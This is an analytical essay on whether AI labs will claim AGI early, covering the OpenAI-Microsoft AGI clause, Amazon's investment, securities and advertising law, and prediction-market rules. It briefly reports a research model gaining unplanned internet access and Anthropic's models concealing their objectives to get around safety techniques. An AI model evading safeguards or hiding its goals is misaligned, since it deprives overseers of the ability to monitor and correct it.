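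OpenAI has paused some of its training twice. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Even if every day of both pauses had delayed OpenAI's progress by a full day, the total delay would be about 25 days.

A limit that bound every leading lab could do far more. If all of them kept to the historical pace for a year instead of going twice as fast, they would finish the year six months behind where they would otherwise have been. Pachocki has proposed common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that labs would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but sees drawbacks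 in basing limits on loss. Labs held at a certain loss would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train. A limit on loss alone would therefore delay general agents by less time than the limit lasted.

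## The view that a lab will claim AGI early

An agent that can do most office work may be years away, but labs need money and staff now, and calling a model AGI may help them get both. Until April 2026, OpenAI also had a contractual reason to claim AGI, because its contracts with Microsoft attached consequences to it.

### What the AGI clause was worth

The AGI clause is the clearest incentive on record for an early claim. Its value to each company changed as they renegotiated.

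| Terms | Who could declare AGI | What OpenAI would gain | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Sole control of the AGI system | Any license to that system |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI, once its systems could earn investors about $100 billion | The right to limit Microsoft's access to later technology | Some or all of that access |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if a panel of experts agreed | An end to revenue payments and to Microsoft's exclusive rights | The payments, exclusivity and access to research methods |
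| April 2026 | Anyone, with no contractual effect | Nothing | Nothing |

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In an announcement written by Greg Brockman, OpenAI (2019) said it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power without becoming a product company, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The contract became public only in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter.

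By 2023, OpenAI's website said that its nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI. VentureBeat pointed out that this left the decision to six people. If the board had declared a new model to be AGI, Microsoft could have kept selling the previous model in its office software but would have had no right to the new one.

Declaring AGI would also have been risky for OpenAI, because Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider and main source of money. Board members with a financial stake weren't supposed to take part in the decision, either, because the rules OpenAI set when it created its for-profit arm barred them from voting where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

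### The $100 billion test

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, and an agreement from that year reportedly set a very different test for AGI. Willison quotes The Information's account, in which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This maximum existed because OpenAI had capped investors' returns. Its first backers could get at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps went to the nonprofit.

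This made an early declaration much harder. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* argues that the clause favored Microsoft, which meanwhile collected 20% of OpenAI's revenue. Thurrott assumed that the $100 billion was an annual figure, whereas The Information described a total, but the argument holds in either case. However, the clause required only that OpenAI's systems have the *ability* to earn the money, so OpenAI could have tried to declare AGI based on a forecast.

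OpenAI and Microsoft each held a view of AGI that suited its interests. OpenAI's executives apparently thought they had leeway in when to declare AGI, and in 2025 they believed they were close to doing so, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Slashdot's *What is AGI?*. The report describes the $100 billion as one definition the companies had agreed on, so there may have been another that was easier to meet. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already dismissed self-awarded AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He preferred to judge success by whether the world economy was growing at 10%, a test that could take years to meet even if the technology already existed.

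The two were then fighting over OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional for-profit company, which needed Microsoft's approval. Landymore, in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, writes that OpenAI was reportedly considering an antitrust suit if it didn't get its way. The possibility of declaring AGI was useful to OpenAI even if it never did so, since Microsoft had to allow for losing access.

### The panel, and six months without a declaration

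Under the October 2025 agreement, as OpenAI (2025) summarized it, an independent panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. TechRadar's *Microsoft says 'once AGI is declared by OpenAI' it will be verified* describes the earlier clause as one that OpenAI alone could trigger. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end its access to what it was selling.

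Verification would still have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted through 2030. But Microsoft would have gained too, because the limits on computing power for any AGI it built with OpenAI's technology applied only until OpenAI declared AGI.

Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at about 20%. If OpenAI had revenue of $30 billion a year, a verified declaration of AGI would have saved it $6 billion a year. Microsoft would have lost that income, but its stake of about 27% in OpenAI would have given it about $1.6 billion of the saving, leaving it roughly $4.4 billion a year worse off.

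Even a doubtful claim might therefore have been worth making. On the same figures, a 10% chance of convincing the panel would have been worth an expected $600 million a year. Outsiders couldn't estimate the real chance because the companies hadn't said who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, an omission The Decoder criticized in *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*.

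Yet there is no sign that OpenAI asked the panel for a verdict in the six months these terms lasted. Reuters quotes Sam Altman as saying on a podcast late in 2025 that "we built AGI", but the payments to Microsoft continued. This is a serious problem for the view that a lab will formally declare AGI as soon as it would profit from doing so. OpenAI may have held back because the panel could reject its claim, which would have embarrassed the company and gained it nothing. If so, its restraint is weak evidence of what a lab would do when nobody can reject its claim.

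### How the clause ended

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for confirming it, "remains the same". On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended deal that removed AGI from the payment terms. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

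OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early in return for a cap on them and the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider. Quartz (2026) reports testimony from the Musk trial that Microsoft had by then collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through its relationship with OpenAI.

OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public probably made the trade more attractive. A company is hard to value when a fifth of its revenue depends on whether experts decide that it has reached AGI, a term whose meaning is disputed. Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out after events such as hurricanes. Vague terms led to a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane, and the industry has since moved toward easily observed triggers, such as wind speed at a particular place. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for AGI, so OpenAI and Microsoft made the payments independent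 of whether AGI is reached.

The April deal removed the largest known reward for declaring AGI, but it also removed the panel. OpenAI has since been able to call any model AGI without outside agreement.

### Amazon's $35 billion

A second contract may have rewarded AGI. In February 2026, The Information reported that $35 billion of Amazon's planned $50 billion investment in OpenAI would depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing a stock-market listing, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026). The signed letter, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), required Amazon to buy all its remaining shares five business days after it received a "Mandatory Funding Notice". The public version leaves out the conditions that would allow OpenAI to send one.

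Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire takes this as a sign that the hidden milestone wasn't AGI. But a deal could pay out when AGI is reached without stopping then, so his comment doesn't rule out AGI as the milestone.

If the milestone was AGI, Amazon's investment gave OpenAI a much larger reason to claim it than the revenue share did in any one year. But Amazon could also buy the shares whenever it liked, and it did so without any public declaration of AGI. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports, citing a filing of 31 July, that Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after the end of June. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon didn't explain why it had paid. OpenAI already had the money when Brockman spoke in September, so the investment no longer gave it a reason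 to claim AGI.

### Selling shares

Labs still have reasons to impress investors. OpenAI justified its restructuring partly by its need to raise capital on conventional terms, and its February funding round raised $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. If calling a model AGI raised that valuation by 1%, the existing owners would gain $7.3 billion on paper, which exceeds one year's payments to Microsoft in the earlier example.

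The timing of the September statement fits this motive. PYMNTS's *Amazon's $50 Billion OpenAI Investment Could Hinge on AGI* cites reports that OpenAI was aiming to go public in the fourth quarter of 2026, and Brockman spoke four weeks before that quarter began. But nobody has shown that claiming AGI raises a company's valuation. Large investors can look at revenue and customers, and some may ask why a company with AGI still loses money.

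A lab can make a striking claim without using the term "AGI", as Anthropic did when it warned in its stock-market filing that AI research may soon accelerate dramatically. That warning could be more informative to an investor than a claim of AGI, because Anthropic has defined the threshold it means.

### Being first

Fear of losing to a rival has shaped OpenAI from the start. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes emails in which Musk repeatedly worried about Google DeepMind. In January 2018 he wrote that without dramatic action "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance".

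If AGI arrives in pieces, as Brockman thinks, there is no agreed point at which a lab has achieved it, and the first lab to make a plausible claim may get the credit. A lab that waits for better evidence then risks losing that credit to a rival. Suppose a lab sees a 20% chance each quarter that a rival will claim AGI. The chance that no rival has done so after a year is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the lab expects to have a real general agent in three years and waits until then, its chance of still being first to claim AGI is about 7%.

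Calling a model AGI is especially useful to a lab whose model doesn't lead on other measures. At Astra's launch, headlines about AGI drew attention away from the Claude models that outscored it. Brockman's statement probably made the next such claim less valuable, since another executive who says the same thing will only be agreeing with him, though a lab could still be the first to formally declare AGI.

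### Recruits and governments

OpenAI has used its ambitions to recruit since before it had any products. While drafting the December 2015 press release announcing OpenAI, Musk told Altman that the release's "whole point" was to attract top talent. In his draft, Musk admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, and relied on the organization's goal to attract people anyway.

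That is good evidence that the pursuit of AGI attracts researchers, but not that a claim to have reached AGI would attract more of them. Someone who wants to help build the first AGI has less reason to join a lab that says it has already built it. Recruitment therefore seems a better reason for a lab to say that AGI is close than to say that it has been reached.

There is less evidence that a lab would claim AGI to win government favor. The trial exhibits show that OpenAI's founders expected to deal with governments eventually. In July 2017, after Musk warned that China would do whatever it took to obtain their work, Brockman outlined a path that ended in a "government project" at an unknown date. The October 2025 agreement with Microsoft let OpenAI serve US national security customers through any cloud provider, so OpenAI wanted their business too. A lab that says it has AGI could argue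 that its chips and data centers are a national priority, but it might also attract tighter regulation. None of these documents connects a claim of AGI with government favor, so this motive is plausible but largely unproven.

### Why a vague word makes the claim cheap

A claim to have built AGI is hard to disprove unless the speaker defines the term. It is more like a carmaker advertising "the future of driving" than advertising a range of 500 miles, which anyone can test. The imaginary office agent that could do 70% of computer tasks met the "Emerging AGI" standard but failed the one in OpenAI's Charter, so a lab selling it could call it AGI and defend the claim afterward by choosing the standard it met.

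Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" then, according to The Decoder. This goal is narrower than AGI, but OpenAI would still set the test after seeing what it had built.

Even criticism can help a lab that claims AGI, because people who argue over who may announce it, or over which model was first, tend to assume that there is something to announce. When journalists asked in 2023 whether six board members should decide that AGI had arrived, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told VentureBeat that the question distracted from whether OpenAI's claims were legitimate.

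People also come to discount claims that are easy to make. If every lab's president can say "we're there" at a product launch, customers soon learn little from the statement. People would take a formal declaration more seriously, but the company would have to define AGI, and its lawyers would worry about shareholders who later disagreed. The incentives therefore favor frequent, informal claims by executives.

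### What the September statement shows

Brockman's statement at the Astra launch was an informal claim of this kind. Siegler thinks Brockman was using AGI as the marketing term it had become, with no downside to doing so. The setting supports this, since he was presenting a new product to reporters and finished with a slogan that made an easy headline. The Microsoft clause and Amazon's conditional investment can't explain the statement, because neither mattered any longer by then.

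Alternatively, Brockman may have believed what he said. In the 2019 announcement of the Microsoft deal, he described AGI as a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one person. He compared it to a tool that combined the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach, and didn't mention office work or wages. Astra has proved new results on prime numbers and is competent in a very wide range of subjects. It hasn't been shown to be a world expert in most of them, but someone who had pictured AGI this way for seven years could sincerely think Astra was close enough.

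The way he spoke is also evidence that this was not pure salesmanship. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", presented his view as personal and passed up the chance to make a formal declaration. Before the launch, he had also explained at length why computer use mattered so much to him.

Ending the clause made it safer to speak, which fits both readings. Brockman may have held his opinion for months and waited to state it until doing so could do no harm. But the clause can't have stopped everyone at OpenAI from speaking, since Altman said "we built AGI" while it was in force.

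A better test of Brockman's motives would be whether he applies the same standard to other companies' models. Claude Fable 5.1 also has a strong claim to being AGI, and it came out before Astra, but he credited OpenAI's own model. Most likely, he believes that current models have reached AGI, and commercial interest influenced which model he named and when.

Astra's results on ordinary work suggest that it isn't a general agent. If it isn't, then one of the most senior people at a leading lab has already claimed AGI early, with no contractual reward for doing so, and a forecast that counts executives' opinions has come true. There is evidence against a forecast that requires a formal declaration, because OpenAI didn't make one even when it could have saved the company billions of dollars.

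## The view that a lab will wait or avoid the word

A second view is that a lab with a lot to lose will wait to claim AGI until it is sure, or will use another word. OpenAI's restraint while the AGI clause was in force fits this view. The reasons for caution grew during 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public.

### What a company can safely tell investors

Before a US company sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the statement contains a false claim that would matter to a reasonable investor, people who bought the shares can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company that wrote "we have built AGI" in its S-1 would be relying on a court to accept its definition of AGI if buyers sued.

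Hedging a claim only partly protects a lab. US law protects many forecasts by listed companies, but not those made in an initial public offering. Opinions get more protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Suppose a lab wrote "we believe our model is AGI" but left out its own test results, which showed the model failing at 60% of ordinary office tasks. Investors could sue over the omission even if the belief was sincere.

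Courts usually dismiss vague boasts as puffery, so a slogan carries the least legal risk and a defined claim of AGI carries the most. The risk was relatively low for both Brockman's personal opinion and his closing slogan at the Astra launch.

Brockman also spoke while OpenAI was considering going public. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported in June that OpenAI had submitted a confidential draft S-1 and hadn't decided when to go public. US law limits what a company may say to promote its shares before an offering. Anthropic (2026) announced its own draft that month under an SEC rule that permits only basic facts about the planned sale. Companies may still advertise their products to customers as usual, so OpenAI was free to launch Astra. But a formal declaration of AGI would have been hard to present as ordinary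 product news, which may be one reason Brockman didn't make one.

### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), made public on 26 October, states on its cover that the company's public purpose is the responsible development of "advanced AI", a phrase that doesn't commit it to any threshold. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading that the company wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

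The risk section is far from normal, though. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counts about 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models' abilities may grow faster than its safety measures.

The website The State of AI argues that this candor means more than Anthropic's earlier warnings, because the company now makes such statements under legal liability, whereas talking about extinction used to be an easy way to stand out. This is only partly right, because investors sue companies for leaving out a danger and hardly ever for warning of one that didn't materialize. A lab can therefore tell investors that its technology might end civilization at little legal risk. Claiming to have built AGI would be riskier,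 because that is a statement about the product they are paying for. Filings will probably describe many alarming possibilities but make fairly modest claims about what the models can already do.

Selling shares encourages restraint, but it also gives a lab a reason to show progress. Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends largely on having the best models. In Mowshowitz's reading, its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails. A company that has told investors this can show them progress through revenue, benchmark scores or its own research thresholds, without claiming AGI.

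### What the law on advertising forbids

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims whether or not a company sells shares. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. Advertisers also need a reasonable basis for any factual claim before they make it.

In 2024 the FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company settled for $193,000. Its claim was testable because it compared the service with a particular profession. A lab would run a similar risk if it advertised an agent as able to replace a payroll clerk. Welcoming customers to "the AGI era" would be less risky because that claim is much harder to test.

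Consumer law therefore gives a lab more reason to avoid defining AGI than to avoid using the word. If OpenAI advertised Astra as AGI and cited its Charter, it would need evidence that the model met the Charter's definition. The settlement was tiny for a frontier lab, but an investigation can also force a company to disclose internal test results, which could do more damage than a fine.

### Regulators and a frightened public

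A lab that says it has AGI also gives governments a reason to intervene. Anthropic lists "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" among the consequences of developing models too fast, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, includes possible nationalization among the political risks.

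Anthropic has already been harmed by a dispute with the government. It refused to give the military blanket permission to use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated it a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. All this happened without anyone declaring that Claude was AGI, and a lab that did make such a claim would be telling the government that it owned something of enormous strategic value.

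The public was uneasy too. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* responded with a mock risk factor for the coming share offerings, which gave no guarantee that the company's products would not cause civilization to collapse.

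OpenAI's leaders gave the public mixed signals that month. On the day Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, Axios published an interview in which Sam Altman said the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reports that he also said OpenAI was already slowing parts of its development. OpenAI had just disclosed that Astra, which it was selling, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without a person directing each step.

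Fear may deter labs less than this suggests, because it can also help them sell their products. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products as so good that they are dangerous. The company was worth $965 billion by then, so its warnings had not scared off investors. Public alarm seems a better reason to avoid a formal declaration of AGI, which could prompt hearings and new laws, than to avoid striking language in general.

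### Credibility, and a promise in OpenAI's Charter

A company can make its first AGI claim only once. If the model turns out to be unable to handle a month's invoices, the company will have little new to claim when it releases one that can. This matters more now that labs release models every few weeks, because waiting for the next model takes little time and may give a lab a much stronger case.

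So far, though, the market has hardly reacted to such claims. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote on X that Astra had achieved AGI, and Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, tried to explain why investors didn't care. If they don't care, a lab gains little from an early claim. It also risks little, since people who never believed the claim won't feel deceived when it fails. Credibility is a strong reason for restraint only if people would take the declaration seriously.

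OpenAI also has its own reason to be careful with the word. In its 2018 Charter, it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Taken literally, this promise gives OpenAI a reason not to admit that a rival is close. Anthropic describes itself as safety-conscious, and the AI Futures Project's November range for TED-AI before 2028 includes probabilities above 50%. A forecaster in the upper part of that range who thought Anthropic was ahead could argue that the condition had been met, but OpenAI has continued to compete.

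But the promise gives OpenAI no reason to delay its own claim, and may even encourage an early one. It applies only if the other project gets close to AGI before OpenAI does, so OpenAI could argue that it no longer applies once OpenAI has AGI. It also leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival shares its values and how likely the rival is to succeed. Even if OpenAI still considers itself bound by the promise, nobody outside the company can easily enforce it.

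### What other labs say instead

Anthropic has mostly dropped the term. In an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei called "AGI" imprecise and loaded with science-fiction associations, and said he preferred "powerful AI". The company still makes bold predictions. It forecast powerful AI by early 2027, and according to Ortutay, Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet. Anthropic could therefore reach every threshold it has described without claiming AGI.

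Google DeepMind still uses the term AGI but has not yet claimed to have achieved it. Its researchers have published a grid of AGI levels and a ten-faculty profile, so a careless announcement would be embarrassing because outsiders could check it against the lab's own criteria. In September 2025, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said it was "nonsense" to call current models PhD-level intelligences, since they could still fail at simple mathematics. Models have improved a great deal since then, but his standard requires consistency, and agents that fail at a third of what a job requires would still not meet it.

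Microsoft's leaders have shifted to goals other than AGI. Satya Nadella's preferred test is 10% growth in the world economy, which measures the effects of wide use. In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI announced a team to pursue what he called "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays under human control and serves people. A lab that adopts a name for something beyond AGI can skip announcing AGI.

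These habits make a formal declaration by one of the three less likely, but not all of them are signs of patience. A forecaster who counts only uses of "AGI" would record Anthropic as silent, although it has made some of the boldest predictions in the industry. Forecasts of whether labs will claim too much should instead track whether they say a system can do most jobs, whatever they call it.

### A lab that has one and keeps quiet

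A lab could also build a general agent and not tell anyone. The best reason to do so is that the agent could speed up the lab's own research. If it doubled the pace, six months of secret use would give the lab a year's progress, while its rivals made six months' worth. If the lab sold the agent, its rivals' staff could use it too. Silence would also postpone regulation and give thieves and foreign governments less reason to target the lab.

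Labs already withhold models stronger than the ones they sell, as OpenAI did with the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Anthropic told investors that its models "increasingly perform" its research, including safety research, and that it could lose visibility into parts of its own operations as a result.

A lab might also stay silent because it doesn't know it has a general agent. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behavior. And a lab that tests its models mainly on code and mathematics might never test one on three months of work in an accounts department.

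Keeping such a system off the market for long would be expensive, because the lab would lose sales while still paying for computing. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, and some of those agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. The system would also be hard to keep secret, since hundreds of employees would know about it and any of them could resign and talk.

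A company that sells shares would also run a legal risk by hiding such a system. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. If a lab warned that its models *could* become too capable for its safety measures, and it knew that one already had, the warning might be misleading. This would make it harder for a lab to hide what the system does, though it wouldn't force the lab to use the word "AGI".

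A lab is therefore quite likely to conceal a general agent for a few months while testing it and using it internally, which is to some extent normal practice, but it seems unlikely to do so for years. It is more plausible that a lab would stay silent about AGI for that long while openly selling the agent as a "work assistant" and leaving others to argue about whether it is AGI.

### Who could show that a claim was false

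Once a lab sells a model, anyone can test it. Epoch AI didn't need OpenAI's permission to test Astra on its own staff's work. Astra's failure didn't refute Brockman, because he hadn't named a standard it had to meet. If he had said that Astra could do most office jobs unsupervised, Epoch's result would have been good evidence against him.

Claims about unreleased models are much harder to check. Even METR's team at Anthropic did not try the unreleased models. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to go ahead with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. They could check whether an internal system does what the lab says, if the lab lets them run it on ordinary work and publish the failures.

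Government reviews are more limited than they sound. Brockman told reporters that the US government had examined Astra before release and found nothing to change. Constantin points out that the review was voluntary and that its framework expressly disclaims preclearance, so a company can't treat the review as official approval. A finding that a model needs no changes also doesn't show whether it can do an accountant's job. The European Commission can evaluate models itself, but only once they are on the market, so it can't evaluate a system that a lab keeps internal.

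No public body has the job of deciding whether a claim of AGI is true. The expert panel in the old Microsoft contract would have decided this, but only for OpenAI. Evaluators can still test particular abilities, and journalists can still ask the lab which abilities it means.

### What the prediction markets count as an announcement

Prediction markets let people bet on whether a company will announce AGI. A contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 44 cents implies a chance of about 44%. Each market's rules determine what counts as an announcement, and the rules differ more than you would expect from the markets' titles.

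The broadest contract, from the exchange Kalshi, covers any company. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* reproduces the rules, which require the company to officially and explicitly announce that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Descriptions such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't qualify. Kalshi's narrower contract, shown in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, pays if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI", and Kalshi verifies the outcome using OpenAI as its only source.

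Polymarket, a rival exchange, worded its 2025 contract more loosely. According to the text Struct reproduces, the contract would have paid if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announced that it had created an AGI. Official information from OpenAI was the primary source, but a consensus of credible reporting also counted. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* classifies Polymarket's next contract as relying on several sources, with no rule for choosing between them if they conflict. An approved user proposes the outcome, and it stands unless somebody disputes it.

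| Contract | Deadline | Price of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, any company | Before 2029 | 64% |
| Kalshi, any company | Before 2030 | 71% |
| Kalshi, any company | Before 2031 | 73% |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | Before 2027 | 15% |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | Before 2028 | 26% |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | Before 2030 | 44% |
| Polymarket, OpenAI | End of 2025 | 0.1% at the last trades |
| Polymarket, OpenAI | Before 2027 | 12% (June 2026) |

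Brockman's statement doesn't meet Kalshi's rule for any company, because it was a personal opinion and not an official announcement. The case is harder to decide under wording like Polymarket's 2025 rule, because a company's president is surely an official representative and "we're there" sounds like an announcement, even if he spoke only for himself. Looking for a consensus of reporting wouldn't settle it either, because journalists disagreed about whether the company had claimed AGI.

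An earlier case suggests that traders read such rules strictly. Altman remarked late in 2025 that "we built AGI", but "Yes" in that year's Polymarket contract still sold for a tenth of a cent in its last trades. Traders apparently did not count a chief executive's offhand remark as an announcement.

If the two Kalshi contracts' prices are from about the same time, they also imply at least a 27% chance that some other company announces AGI before 2030 and OpenAI doesn't. But that company doesn't have to be a frontier lab, because the rules allow any publicly traded company and any private one that at least two of the listed news organizations cover. A small software firm hoping to raise its share price could settle the contract by announcing AGI in a press release. The 71% is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that Google DeepMind or Anthropic will announce AGI.

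The prices may also not reflect what insiders know. Kalshi bars people who hold important non-public information from trading, and Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* describes companies scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. These markets also can't expose a false claim, since they pay out on the announcement whether or not it is true.

### When an early claim pays

A simple rule, invented here for illustration, combines the reasons for claiming and for waiting. Let *g* be the gain from claiming AGI first, *r* the chance that a rival claims it first if the lab waits, *q* the chance that somebody shows an immediate claim to be wrong, and *L* the loss if that happens.

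A lab that claims now can expect *g* − *qL*. A lab that waits gets *g* only if no rival goes first, so it can expect (1 − *r*)*g*. Claiming now is better when *g* − *qL* is greater than (1 − *r*)*g*, which simplifies to:

*rg* > *qL*

Suppose *r* is 0.5, *g* is 10 and *L* is 30. The left side is 5, so claiming is worthwhile if *q* is below 5/30, or about 17%. If *g* and *L* are in billions of dollars, the gain is about 1% of Anthropic's June valuation and the loss is about 3%.

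The rule assumes that only the first lab to claim AGI gains anything, and that a claim made after waiting is safe. Neither assumption is quite true. A lab would lose less by waiting if the second lab to claim AGI still got half the gain, but it would also benefit less from waiting if a later claim still carried some risk. The table changes one part of the example at a time, except in the last row.

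| Situation | Claim now if *q* is below |
|---|---|
| The original example | 17% |
| A rival is less likely to go first (*r* = 0.27) | 9% |
| The second claimant gets half the gain | 8% |
| A later claim still has a 10% chance of failing | 22% |
| A formal declaration with heavy legal exposure (*L* = 100) | 5% |
| An executive's casual remark (*g* = 2, *L* = 3) | 33% |

The chance of being shown wrong, *q*, depends heavily on how the lab words its claim. If a lab formally declared today that its model met OpenAI's Charter definition, evaluators could point to the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's trials, and *q* would be far above any figure in the table. If an executive says "we're there" without defining the term, *q* is close to zero, and even a small gain makes the remark worthwhile. A lab that follows this rule would let its executives talk freely about AGI but make no formal claim until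 it had an agent that could pass a test it was willing to name.
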